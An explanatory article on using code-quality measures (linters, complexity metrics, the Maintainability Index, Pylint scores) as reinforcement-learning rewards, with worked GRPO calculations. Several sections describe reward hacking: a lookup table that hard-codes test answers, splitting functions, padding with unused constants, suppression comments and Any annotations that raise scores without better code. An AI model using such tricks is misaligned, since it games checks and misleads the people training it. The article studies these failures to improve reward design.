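# Code quality as a training reward: why readability, maintainability and lint rules are hard to specify

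## What code quality means and how a training reward is computed

Code quality, as distinct from correctness, is how easily people can read, understand and change a program. Language models learn much of their coding skill through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, an automatic check gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring programs more likely. The check is usually a set of tests, short pieces of code that run the program and compare its output with the right answer. Passing them shows that the program works on the tested inputs, but shows very little about whether someone else can change it. Researchers have therefore tried adding other checks to the reward, such as style checkers, complexity measures and language models that grade code.

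Take a function that prices a parcel. Here is one version:

```python
HANDLING_FEE = 3
HEAVY_LIMIT_KG = 20
HEAVY_SURCHARGE = 10
RATE_PER_KG = {"standard": 2, "express": 5}

def shipping_cost(weight_kg, service):
    cost = HANDLING_FEE + RATE_PER_KG[service] * weight_kg
    if weight_kg > HEAVY_LIMIT_KG:
        cost += HEAVY_SURCHARGE
    return cost
```

And here is another:

```python
def shipping_cost(w, s):
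    if s == "express":
        if w > 20:
            return 3 + 5 * w + 10
        else:
            return 3 + 5 * w
    else:
        if w > 20:
            return 3 + 2 * w + 10
        else:
            return 3 + 2 * w
```

A test file might check that a 10 kg parcel costs 23 by standard service and 53 by express, and that a 30 kg parcel costs 73 by standard and 163 by express. Both functions return the correct price in all four cases. If the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, both get 1.

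Suppose the handling fee rises from 3 to 4. A maintainer has to change it in one place in the first version but four in the second, where missing one leaves the wrong price for only some parcels, such as heavy standard ones. Adding an overnight service takes one new dictionary entry in the first version and another pair of branches in the second. Until someone makes that change, the first version stops with an error when given an overnight parcel, while the second silently charges the standard rate. None of the four tests includes an overnight parcel, so this difference doesn't affect either function's test results.

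### Correctness, readability, understandability, maintainability

The usual reference for code quality terms is ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard whose current edition divides software product quality into nine characteristics (ISO/IEC, 2023). Whether a program works falls under one of these, functional suitability, and more narrowly under functional correctness, which is a product's capability to give its users accurate results.

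Maintainability is a separate characteristic. Its definition, as reproduced by arc42, a project that publishes material on software architecture, is how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify the product. arc42 also quotes a technical report by Kazman and colleagues, who measure maintainability by how much work changes require and add that this may depend on who does the work and how skilled they are. Maintainability therefore can't be judged from the source text alone. For example, changing the nested function above takes less work for its author than for a newcomer.

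Under a note to the ISO/IEC definition, maintainability can mean either an inherent property of the product or what maintainers experience when they work on it. A 2026 draft of the companion standard on measurement (ISO/IEC, 2026) includes measures that fit both readings. It covers five parts of maintainability: modularity, reusability, analysability (how easily someone can diagnose a fault or find the parts to modify), modifiability and testability. One modularity measure is the share of modules whose cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through the code, stays under a threshold that each project sets. A reusability measure is the share of modules that follow the project's coding rules. The modifiability measures instead compare the time that changes took with the time people expected, and count the changes that maintainers finished on schedule without causing a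 failure.

A program can compute the complexity and rule-conformity figures from source code in seconds, but getting the modifiability figures requires timing people as they make real changes. Reinforcement learning has to score many programs quickly, which pushes reward designers towards the figures a program can compute.

Readability and understandability aren't among the five parts. Readability is a reader's judgement of how easy code is to read, so researchers measure it by asking readers. Understandability is how quickly and correctly a reader can work out what the code does, so researchers have to set readers a task, such as predicting an output, and mark the answers. The two can differ, because readers may rate a function highly for its tidy layout and pleasant names and then get its behaviour wrong. Maintainability is how easily and safely people can change the code later, and it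 requires more than either.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, treats readability and maintainability as one dimension that covers naming, structure, complexity, idiomatic style and documentation. Combining them makes the studies easier to sort, but it hides cases where code is easy to read but hard to change, such as a clear function that somebody has copied into eight files. The review keeps correctness separate and uses it as a control, so a technique that makes code tidier by breaking it does not count as an improvement.

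### Tools that inspect code without running it

A static analyzer is a program that inspects code without running it. One kind, the linter, reports violations of style and structure rules, which are called findings. Another kind, the type checker, looks for operations that could receive the wrong type of value, such as text where the code expects a number. A complexity metric is a number computed from the code's structure, mostly its branching and nesting.

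Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several such tools for Python into one reward and gave examples of what each tool detects. Pylint, a linter, reports missing docstrings (the short descriptions at the top of a function), poor names, and functions with too many arguments or branches. Radon measures complexity and flags functions with too many paths. Mypy, a type checker, reports missing type annotations and arguments of the wrong type.

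Of those checks, the complexity count ranks the two parcel functions correctly, with two paths through the first version and four through the second. The docstring rule doesn't distinguish them because neither has a docstring, and neither has type annotations. None of the example findings on the list covers the main reason the second version is hard to change, which is that the handling fee appears four times.

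### From a score to a changed model

In reinforcement learning on code, the trainer takes a programming task that comes with tests and has the model write several programs for it. The programs differ because the model generates text partly at random. The trainer runs each program, computes its reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring programs more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. It then repeats the process with the next task.

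A common method for the adjustment is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that expense by taking the average reward of the group as the expectation. For each program it computes an advantage:

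A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r is the program's reward. Suppose the model writes four programs for the parcel task, and two of them are the functions above.

| Program | Tests | r | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named constants | all pass | 1 | +1 |
| Nested branches | all pass | 1 | +1 |
| Surcharge of 9 instead of 10 | two fail | 0 | −1 |
| Syntax error | all fail | 0 | −1 |

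The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, dividing by the group size, is also 0.5. The reward here arrives only at the end, so every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a program gets that program's advantage. The four copies of the handling fee therefore get the same upward push as the named constants. GRPO limits each update by clipping the change in each token's probability and penalizing the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

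When all four programs pass, the mean reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula divides by zero. *OR Else* (2026) gives the usual kind of safeguard, a small positive floor under the standard deviation. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the group, however much the programs differ in quality.

Suppose the reward has two terms, a correctness term from the tests and a quality term from a quality check. If all four programs pass and the quality term adds 0.02 to two of them, the rewards are 1.02, 1.02, 1.00 and 1.00. The mean is 1.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as in the group where half the programs were broken. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a quality term with a tiny weight can still have a large effect. In any group where every program passes, the quality term alone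 determines the direction of the update, provided the standard deviation stays above the floor. Strong models produce many such groups on tasks that are easy for them, unless the trainer filters those tasks out.

### Why tests became the usual reward

A test reward takes very little code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a minimal Python version that writes the candidate program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if they don't. A comment in the code warns that real training needs a hardened sandbox, since the model's programs can do anything. No person has to look at the output. The score depends on what the program does, so two programs that behave the same get the same reward, even if they are worded differently. This is the right property for a correctness reward, and it is also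 why the two parcel functions tie.

The approach is still used for agents, which are models that work through a codebase in many steps. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes coding agents trained with GRPO on test results alone, without a reward model (a second model trained to output scores).

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards from running code remain dominant, while rewards from learned preferences are growing fastest. They group rewards by whether they come from deterministic tools such as compilers, tests and analyzers, from comparison with a reference answer, or from learned evaluators. They advise starting with the most faithful check the task allows, which for runnable code means running it, and using other signals only to supplement that check.

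The helper rewards are useful because test rewards are often sparse. If every program in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and the model can't learn which failure came closest. One system in the survey, PPO-Coder, therefore adds points for structural similarity to a reference solution. Tests on large repositories can also be slow and costly, and another system, SWE-RL, replaces them with a comparison to the human developers' patch.

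The part of Masud and colleagues' survey most relevant to code quality covers how to combine the reward terms. They found that a fixed weighted sum is common, and they warn against sums in which a good score on a secondary measure, such as lint, can make up for failed tests. With equal weights, a broken program with a perfect lint score gets 0 + 1, the same total as a working program with the worst possible lint score, which gets 1 + 0. They favour a gate, which counts the secondary score only if the program passes its tests.

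Readability doesn't fit neatly into their three families. Masud and colleagues list it among the qualities that learned evaluators judge, but rewarding low linter counts in the hope of getting readable code relies on a deterministic tool. They also suggest grounding rewards in deterministic signals, such as tests and static analyzers, to make the rewards easier to verify. This protects against an evaluator whose standards drift during training, but a linter's consistency is not evidence that its counts track what readers think. Under the survey's proposed reporting standard, authors would report the rank correlation between the proxy and the real target wherever they have both, which addresses this problem more directly. That is often feasible for correctness, but the real target for readability is the judgment of a panel of human readers, and for maintainability it is the effort required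 by changes that nobody has made yet.

Evidence is mixed on whether models with higher pass rates also write higher-quality code. Kadam cites a preprint from Sonar, which sells static analysis, that found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Kadam classes the preprint as grey literature, which is reasonable given Sonar's commercial interest, and it counts analyzer findings, which are only a proxy for quality. In Kadam's own comparison of thirteen current models, maintainability rose with capability. But this is a pattern across models, and it gives a trainer no way to rank two programs that both pass.

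### Proxies and reward hacking

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one wants. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls that quality the "true reward", meaning whatever the designer had in mind but could not write down. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the designer meant that reward to encourage.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their definition compares policies, or ways of behaving. A code model's policy is its habits of writing programs. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A tie under either reward doesn't count. The test reward gives both parcel functions the same score, so this pair doesn't make it hackable.

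It takes only one more program to get a real reversal:

```python
def shipping_cost(w, s):
    return {(10, "standard"): 23, (10, "express"): 53,
            (30, "standard"): 73, (30, "express"): 163}[w, s]
```

This program passes all four tests but fails on an 11 kg parcel. The program with the surcharge of 9 is right for every parcel up to 20 kg but gets a reward of 0. A shop owner would rather have the second program, but the first gets the higher test reward.

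So tests are a proxy too, even for correctness. *CodeMidas* cites earlier work in which larger test suites exposed wrong programs that the original suites had accepted. The known remedy is to write more tests, and a single 11 kg case is enough to catch the lookup table. A complexity score would not catch it, because the table has only one path, fewer than either honest version. All three programs score the same on the four original tests, so adding a complexity term to the reward would rank the table first.

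## How linters and metrics score code, and how the score can rise without better code

Like the complexity score, other automatic checks count something in the text, such as symbols, lines or rule violations, and put the counts into a formula. The formulas are short enough to work out by hand. The nested parcel function is a convenient test case because its main fault, the repeated handling fee, is already known.

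### Cyclomatic complexity

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, wanted a way to divide programs into modules that people could test and maintain. The usual practice was to cap a module's length, for example at 50 lines. He objected that 50 lines can hold 25 consecutive if-statements, which allow about 33.5 million different routes through the code. His alternative treats a function as a graph, in which each node is a block of code that runs straight through and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. The complexity is

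v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes, and p the number of separate graphs (1 for a single function). The nested parcel function has three tests, four return statements and one exit point, which makes eight nodes. Ten edges connect them, so v = 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. McCabe also proved a shortcut, which is to count the decisions and add one. Three ifs give 4 again, and the version with named constants, which has one if, gets 2.

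The result is the number of independent paths, the smallest set that can be combined to generate all the others. The 25 if-statements therefore score 26, not 33.5 million. This makes the metric useful for planning tests. Under the structured testing method described in a report from NIST, the US standards institute, a module needs exactly as many tests as its cyclomatic complexity. But McCabe showed that adding or removing non-branching statements leaves v unchanged, so a 200-line function without a branch scores 1. The repeated handling fee doesn't affect v either.

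A tool that counts decisions in code needs a rule for which constructs of a modern language qualify. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, in the documentation for the Python tool Radon, lists one point for each `if`, `elif`, loop, `except` branch, comprehension and Boolean operator. It also lists one point for each `assert`, a line that stops the program if a stated assumption is false. Deleting an `assert` therefore improves the score, even if the line told readers something useful.

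### Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index

Halstead volume measures a program as a string of symbols:

V = N × log₂ η

Here N is the total number of symbols and η (eta) is the number of distinct ones. A University of Miami course page counts fixed symbols and reserved words as operators, and everything else, such as names and numbers, as operands. By that rule the nested function has 34 operators (12 distinct) and 23 operands (9 distinct), so N = 57, η = 21 and V = 57 × log₂ 21 ≈ 250. This is roughly the number of bits needed to write the function if every symbol came from a fixed list of 21.

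The version with named constants uses fewer symbols (48) but more distinct ones (31), because every constant adds a name. Its Halstead volume is 238, only 5% lower than the other version's. NIST re-examined Halstead's definitions in a technical note and took no position on whether the measures are valid.

The Maintainability Index combines volume with complexity and length. As van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, tells its history, Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister began with a set of systems at Hewlett-Packard, written in C and Pascal and between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long. Engineers rated how maintainable each system was, from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister then calculated 40 metrics for every system and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. Without its comment term, which some tools leave out, the formula is

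MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

where G is cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of source lines. Higher is supposed to be better. For the nested function:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln 250 − 0.23 × 4 − 16.2 ln 11 = 171 − 28.72 − 0.92 − 38.85 ≈ 102.5

The version with named constants gets 106.5. The higher-scoring version is two lines shorter, which accounts for more than three of the four points between them, while the difference in branching accounts for less than half a point. This fits van Deursen's main objection that volume, complexity and line count all rise with size, so a plain line count would be nearly as informative and easier to understand. He also objects that the index averages its inputs over files, which can hide a few very bad files.

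The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which promoted the index in the 1990s, advised users to test the coefficients on each major system. Van Deursen found that toolmakers kept the old coefficients, though they did change other parts of the formula. Microsoft's Visual Studio multiplies the result by 100/171 and rates any score of 20 or more as highly maintainable. That threshold is about 34 on the original scale, whereas a 1994 paper on the index set it at 85. Van Deursen could find no justification for the change. The SEI version, as Radon gives it, uses base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones but keeps the same coefficients. This change alone lowers the nested function's score from 102.5 to 72.6, which is below the 1994 threshold.

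Some versions also add a term for comments:

50 sin(√(2.4 C))

In Radon's version, C is the percentage of comment lines, converted from degrees to radians. If a tenth of the lines are comments, C is 0.175 and the comment term adds 30 points before rescaling. To gain as much by cutting lines, a programmer would have to shrink the file to less than a sixth of its length. The bonus peaks at 50 points, when nearly 60% of the lines are comments. According to Radon's programming guide, the tool can also count multi-line strings, the usual form of a longer docstring, as comments.

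The sign of this term differs between tools. The metrics tool kimun converts to radians, as Radon does, but big-code-analysis keeps the percentage on a 0 to 100 scale, so at C = 10 the same formula subtracts 49 points. A model trained on Radon's or kimun's index would learn to add comments at this level, whatever they said, while one trained on big-code-analysis's index would learn to avoid them. Radon's documentation calls the index "very experimental" and advises users to take it less seriously than the other metrics.

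### Cognitive complexity

The company SonarSource designed cognitive complexity to fix a fault in cyclomatic complexity. Its white paper, *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), compares a function that sums prime numbers using nested loops with one that turns a number into a word using a list of cases. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, though the nested loops are harder to follow.

Campbell's rules add one point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as a loop, an if, an else or an error handler. Most of these also get an extra point for every level of nesting around them, but an else doesn't, because the reader has already made that mental effort at the if. A whole list of cases adds one point, and so does a run of identical logical operators (`a and b and c`). Recursion adds a point, and an early return adds none. Under these rules the primes function scores 7 and the list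 of cases scores 1.

In the nested parcel function, the outer if and its else add one point each. Each inner if adds two, because it is nested one level deep, and each inner else adds one. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 × (2 + 1) = 8. The version with named constants scores 1.

Defining a function adds nothing to a Cognitive Complexity score. Campbell wanted the metric to encourage good practice, and a well-named function lets a reader take in several statements as one call. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner pooled data from ten earlier studies in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020). They found that the score correlated with how long people took to understand code and how they rated it, but the results for whether people answered correctly were mixed.

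Here are the values for the two honest functions and the lookup table:

| Metric | Named constants | Nested branches | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Source lines | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Halstead volume | 238 | 250 | 206 |
| Maintainability Index, no comment term | 106.5 | 102.5 | 125.3 |

Every metric correctly ranks the named constants above the nested branches, but every metric also ranks the lookup table first. Counting the quality score only when the tests pass would not change that, because the table passes all four tests.

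### The Pylint score

A linter produces a list of findings, and a reward needs a number. Pylint's *Standard Checkers* documents the default conversion:

score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactor + convention) / statements)

In Pylint, errors are probable bugs, warnings are Python-specific problems, refactor messages concern poor structure, and convention messages concern style. If Pylint can't process the file, the score is 0. According to Pylint's FAQ, versions before 2.13.0 had no lower limit, so the same bad file could get a large negative score from an old version and 0 from a new one.

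The nested function has eight statements: the `def` line, three ifs and four returns. Suppose Pylint reports four findings, two for missing docstrings (one for the file and one for the function) and two for an unnecessary `else` after a `return`. The score is 10 − 10 × 4/8 = 5. The version with named constants has nine statements and would score 7.8 if it had only the two docstring findings.

In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) divide the Pylint score by ten and use it as a training reward. Their models write a program by filling in masked tokens over several passes, and rewards from tests are very sparse on hard tasks. They fix the Pylint version and rules so that the reward doesn't shift during training, and they run Pylint only on code that parses. Some training runs use only this reward, without any tests, so any rewrite that raises the Pylint score raises the reward.

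### Rewrites that raise the scores

Start with a cut through the middle of the nested function:

```python
def shipping_cost(w, s):
    if s == "express":
        if w > 20:
            return 3 + 5 * w + 10
        else:
            return 3 + 5 * w
    return shipping_cost_rest(w)

def shipping_cost_rest(w):
    if w > 20:
        return 3 + 2 * w + 10
    else:
        return 3 + 2 * w
```

The fee still appears four times, and a reader now has to look in two places to find out how it applies. The original function had a cyclomatic complexity of 4, while the two new ones have 3 and 2, which raises the total to 5. A function's complexity is its number of decisions plus one, and McCabe proved that the complexity of a collection of functions is the sum of their complexities. So d decisions spread over k functions give a total of d + k and an average of 1 + d/k. Splitting the code into more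 functions moves the average towards 1 without removing any decisions.

The trainer has to choose which of these numbers to reward, and each has a drawback. Rewarding a low average or a low maximum favours splitting functions at arbitrary points. Rewarding a low total penalizes every helper function, even a good one, unless it removes a repeated decision. Cognitive complexity avoids this penalty because a new function adds nothing to the score, and in this example the total falls from 8 to 6 because the split removes a level of nesting. There is a case for giving each service its own function, with a name such as `standard_cost`, but the total is still 6 if the second function is called `shipping_cost_rest`.

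Splitting a long file into two shorter ones raises the Maintainability Index even more. Halving the length adds 16.2 × ln 2, or about 11 points, to the unscaled index of each file, and halving the volume adds another 3.6. The good and bad parcel functions differed by only 4 points.

The Pylint score can be raised in a different way, because it divides the number of findings by the number of statements. Adding eight unused constants with well-formed names to the top of the nested file spreads its four findings over 16 statements and raises the score from 5 to 7.5. With 32 such constants, the score reaches 9. A trainer can remove the division and count findings directly, but then the shortest code tends to score best, since every extra statement is another chance of a finding. Kadam's review found reinforcement learning policies that had ended up writing trivial code.

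It is also possible to remove the findings themselves:

```python
"""Shipping cost."""
from typing import Any

def shipping_cost(w: Any, s: Any) -> Any:
    """Shipping cost."""
    # pylint: disable=no-else-return
    # (the original eleven-line function's body follows, unchanged)
```

Both docstrings now exist, though they only repeat the function's name. The annotation `Any` satisfies a rule that requires annotations, but it makes a type checker accept every kind of value, so the checker won't report an error if someone passes the word "heavy" as a weight. The `disable` comment is a suppression comment, a standard linter feature that switches off a rule for part of a file. The four findings are gone and the score is 10, compared with 7.8 for the version with named constants. If the trainer also uses Radon's Maintainability Index, the suppression comment raises that score too, because it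 counts as a comment line.

Pylint has messages that report suppressions, but they are off by default. Turning them on doesn't lower the score, because the default formula leaves out their category, "info". A trainer would have to turn them on and change the formula, or strip the suppression comments before running the linter. A model could also avoid a missing-docstring finding without a suppression comment by renaming the function to start with an underscore, since Pylint doesn't require docstrings for such functions by default.

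### What a check can detect from code alone

Some loopholes in these formulas are easy to close, such as by banning `Any` or ignoring comments. It is harder to overcome the limits on what information a check has, and those limits differ for different aspects of quality.

Local form is easy to score because a program can check it from the file alone. It can tell whether a line is longer than 100 characters, whether a function has more than five arguments, or whether the code ever mentions a name it imports. The limits are conventions (Pylint's defaults include 12 branches and 50 statements per function), but once a project has chosen them, there is no dispute about the count. A training reward also has the least to add here, since a formatter can fix spacing and line breaks after the model has finished, and other tools can delete unused imports.

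Names and comments need most of all to be accurate, but linters don't check that. Pylint compares names with a pattern, such as lower-case words joined by underscores, and rejects six placeholder names, including `foo` and `bar`. If someone renamed `shipping_cost` to `customer_email`, the new name would still fit the pattern. A comment could give the wrong rate for express parcels without breaking any rule. Type annotations are a partial exception, because a type checker can test them against the code unless the annotation is `Any`.

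A more capable check, such as a language model, could detect that a function's name doesn't match what its code does, but it couldn't always determine which one was wrong. Suppose a function called `monthly_total` adds up seven days of sales. Either the name is wrong or the code has a bug, and deciding which requires knowing what the programmer meant to do.

The repeated handling fee raises a similar problem. Some linters have a rule against unexplained numbers in code, and such a rule could flag every 3 in the nested function. Equal numbers should share a constant only if they have the same meaning, and the digits don't show whether they do. If one 3 is a handling fee and another is the maximum number of delivery attempts, giving them one constant would be a mistake, because changing the fee would then change the number of attempts.

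A check needs the rest of the repository to find duplication between files or to judge how well new code fits a project's conventions. Pylint can compare files, and by default it reports stretches of at least four similar lines, but it has nothing to compare if the trainer gives it only the function the model has just written. With the whole repository, it can find copied lines but may still miss a new function that does the same job as an old one with different code. No program can decide in general whether two functions behave identically. Conventions are just as hard to cover, because a linter can enforce one only if somebody has written a rule for it. For example, one project may return an empty value when it can't find a customer, and another may raise an error.

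Ease of change is the most difficult, because it depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. The version with named constants is better if the handling fee rises or the shop adds an overnight service. But the nested version is better if the shop raises the heavy surcharge to 15 for express parcels only, because a maintainer changes just one number on one line. With named constants, the maintainer has to replace the single surcharge with one for each service and change the line that uses it.

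Experienced programmers would still prefer the named constants, since a fee increase is a more likely request than a special surcharge for one service. That judgement depends on the shop's plans, and the code contains no information about them.

*A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser, 2007) compares the measures in the older international standard on software quality to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. Those measures recorded how the technical staff performed at maintenance and used nothing from the source code. They were based on real changes, but they predict future maintenance only if future work is similar. A measure taken from the code is available before any change happens, but it also depends on a guess about which changes will come.

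### Advice for programmers and rewards for models

People who build linters could fairly reply that these rewrites don't show a fault in their tools. Linters exist to advise programmers who want to write good code. A warning that a function is too complex has done its job if it gets such a programmer to look at the function and decide what to do.

McCabe wrote that programmers on his projects calculated the complexity of each module as they wrote it, and if it went above 10 they had to split out subfunctions or rewrite the module. He called the limit "reasonable, but not magical", and he allowed long lists of cases to exceed it because their complexity was high for a harmless reason. Some evidence suggests that modern programmers act on such warnings too. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe an early SonarSource analysis of 22 open-source projects, in which developers accepted the cognitive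 complexity metric 77% of the time, judging by whether they fixed the code it flagged. As they point out, this doesn't validate the metric as a measure of understandability, but it does suggest that developers found the warnings worth acting on.

Suppression comments make sense in the same setting because rules produce false alarms, and a programmer who has checked one needs a way to keep it from reappearing. Hiding suppressed findings by default is convenient there, since the person reading the report is often the one who suppressed them.

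Linters can work as advice because a programmer looks at the function between seeing a finding and changing the code. In training, nobody does, so a program that hides a finding scores as well as one that fixes the problem. A model won't always learn to hide findings, though. Deleting an unused import is about as easy as suppressing the warning, and a model that already writes reasonable code may mostly produce real fixes. We would need experiments to find out how often models learn to hide findings instead.

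Trainers can make it harder to hide warnings, but they lose some of the judgement that made the tools useful. If they ban suppression comments, a false alarm lowers the model's reward until the model rewrites good code to suit the rule. If they enforce McCabe's complexity limit without his exception for lists of cases, the model can raise its reward by splitting a clear list of 15 cases into two functions.

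## What theory predicts when a partial measure of quality becomes the reward

Even before any experiment, the GRPO formula shows when a quality check can affect training, and how strongly. Write a program's reward as

r = c + w × q

where c is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, q is its quality score from 0 to 1, and w is the weight that the trainer gives to quality.

### When every program passes

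As the four-program example showed, a group in which every program passes has no effect on training under a test-only reward. If each of eight programs has an independent 90% chance of passing, this happens 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this reasoning to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 maths problems and estimated that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong.

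The earlier quality bonus of 0.02 had a full-sized effect on such a group, and the algebra shows that any positive weight would. Since c is 1 for every program, subtracting the mean removes it:

A = (w × q − w × mean of q) / (w × standard deviation of q) = (q − mean of q) / (standard deviation of q)

The weight w has cancelled out. Suppose four of the eight programs have q = 1 and the other four have q = 0.5. The rewards are 2 and 1.5 with w = 1, and 1.01 and 1.005 with w = 0.01. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases.

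Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derived the same cancellation for maths training with a small extra reward based on how certain the model was as it wrote each answer. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, one millionth in theirs. In the example above, that constant starts to matter only when w falls to a few millionths. They also warn that how much the model's parameters change depends on the gradients, the clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, as well as on the advantages.

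Bay and Yearick work out part of this missing step. They prove that, before clipping and the drift penalty, a pass/fail group changes the parameters by a multiplier times a direction, which points from the failing programs towards the passing ones. The multiplier is

√(k × (n − k)) / n

where n is the group size and k is the number of passing programs. For a group of eight it is 0 if all pass or all fail, 0.33 if one fails, and 0.5 if four do. Any two reward values produce the same advantages as 1 and 0, so the result also covers the quality example. An even split between tidy and untidy programs gets the same multiplier, 0.5, as an even split between working and broken ones. The actual change may still be smaller if the tidy and untidy programs differ in only a few tokens.

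Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies very small differences. Suppose seven passing programs have a quality score of 0.80 and one has 0.79 because of one extra linter finding. The seven get +0.38 each and the other gets −2.65, whereas a broken program in a group where half the programs pass gets only −1. If the finding was a false alarm, training heavily penalizes a good program. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and closely spaced, and made little difference when they were sparse and exact. A linter's score has no random noise, but the division magnifies its mistakes in the same way.

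### When some or all programs fail

The weight does matter in a mixed group. Suppose four of the eight programs fail, and each half contains two programs with q = 1 and two with q = 0.5. With w = 0.1, the advantages are 1.05 and 0.95 for the passing programs, and −0.95 and −1.05 for the failing ones. Among programs with the same test result, the tidier ones have an advantage 0.1 higher, compared with 2 higher when every program passed. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains that when a trainer adds rewards before normalizing them, the reward that varies more within the group dominates. Test results vary a lot in a mixed group, but not at all when every program passes or every program fails.

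If every program fails, c is 0 for all of them and the weight cancels again. The tidier half gets +1 and the other half gets −1, so training makes tidy wrong code more likely. This may be one cause of the trivial programs that Kadam's review reported.

A gated reward avoids this:

r = c × (1 + w × q)

Every failing program now gets 0, so a group of programs that all fail has no effect on the style the model learns. The disadvantage is that the model learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

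When the reward adds a quality term, the weights also determine whether a broken program can outrank a working one. This can't happen in the simple formula above if w is below 1, but it can under the reward that Robeyns and Aitchison used, which weights formatting at 0.2, passing tests at 0.3 and quality at 0.5. Their quality score is 1/(1 + W), where W adds up the severity of the findings and a medium finding counts 2.5. A properly formatted program with no findings that fails every test scores 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70, while one that passes every test but has a single medium finding scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5 = 0.64. This calculation doesn't show whether their models learned to exploit the wrong ordering.

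Masud and colleagues recommend gating for this reason. A gate can protect correctness from a bad quality measure, but it changes nothing in groups where everything passes. In those groups, the gated reward is 1 + w × q, the same as the added reward, and w cancels as before, so the gate can't protect quality from a bad measure.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compared weights and gates in maths training, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Like a lint rule, the length limit is exact and easy to satisfy. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Gating the length reward, so that only correct answers could earn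 it, shifted the priority towards correctness more strongly. On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2% to 29%.

Some trainers, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, drop groups in which every sample passes or every sample fails. The effect of a quality term then depends on whether the filter compares total rewards or test results. If it compares total rewards, the quality term keeps all-passing groups in training and alone determines their updates. If it compares test results, the quality term acts only in mixed groups, where its weight relative to the test reward matters.

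### Changing the normalization

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the all-passing example, the advantages become +0.25w and −0.25w. With w = 0.1 they are ±0.025, compared with ±0.5 for an even split between passing and failing programs under a test-only reward. A small weight now has a small effect, as the trainer presumably intended.

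Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. The model used the correct format 76% of the time after ordinary GRPO, but never after GRPO without the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They interpret this as instability. Another possible explanation is that the division had been amplifying the format reward in groups where the calls were equally good, and that without it the format reward was too weak to teach the format.

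Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately, multiplies the results by their weights and then adds them. In the all-passing example, the tests contribute 0 and the quality term contributes +w or −w, so the weight still has an effect. A final normalization over the whole batch rescales every group alike. GDPO still magnifies a 0.01 difference in quality, but the trainer can reduce the effect by lowering the weight. In the same experiment, GDPO produced the correct format 81% of the time.

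These choices don't always matter much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants on school maths with a model of about a billion parameters, and their average accuracies ranged only from 0.497 to 0.537. Two runs of the same variant differed by up to 0.018. But accuracy doesn't measure the effect on a second reward such as code quality.

GRPO also has a length bias, because it divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If two correct responses both have an advantage of +1, each token in a 100-token response gets four times the weight of a token in a 400-token one. If the advantage is negative, the longer response gets a smaller penalty per token. GRPO therefore favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones.

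In the 2025 experiments, wrong answers became much shorter with Dr. GRPO, which also removes this division. Those experiments used a small, older-generation model, but *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern under GRPO in a newer small model, whose wrong responses tended to be longer than its correct ones.

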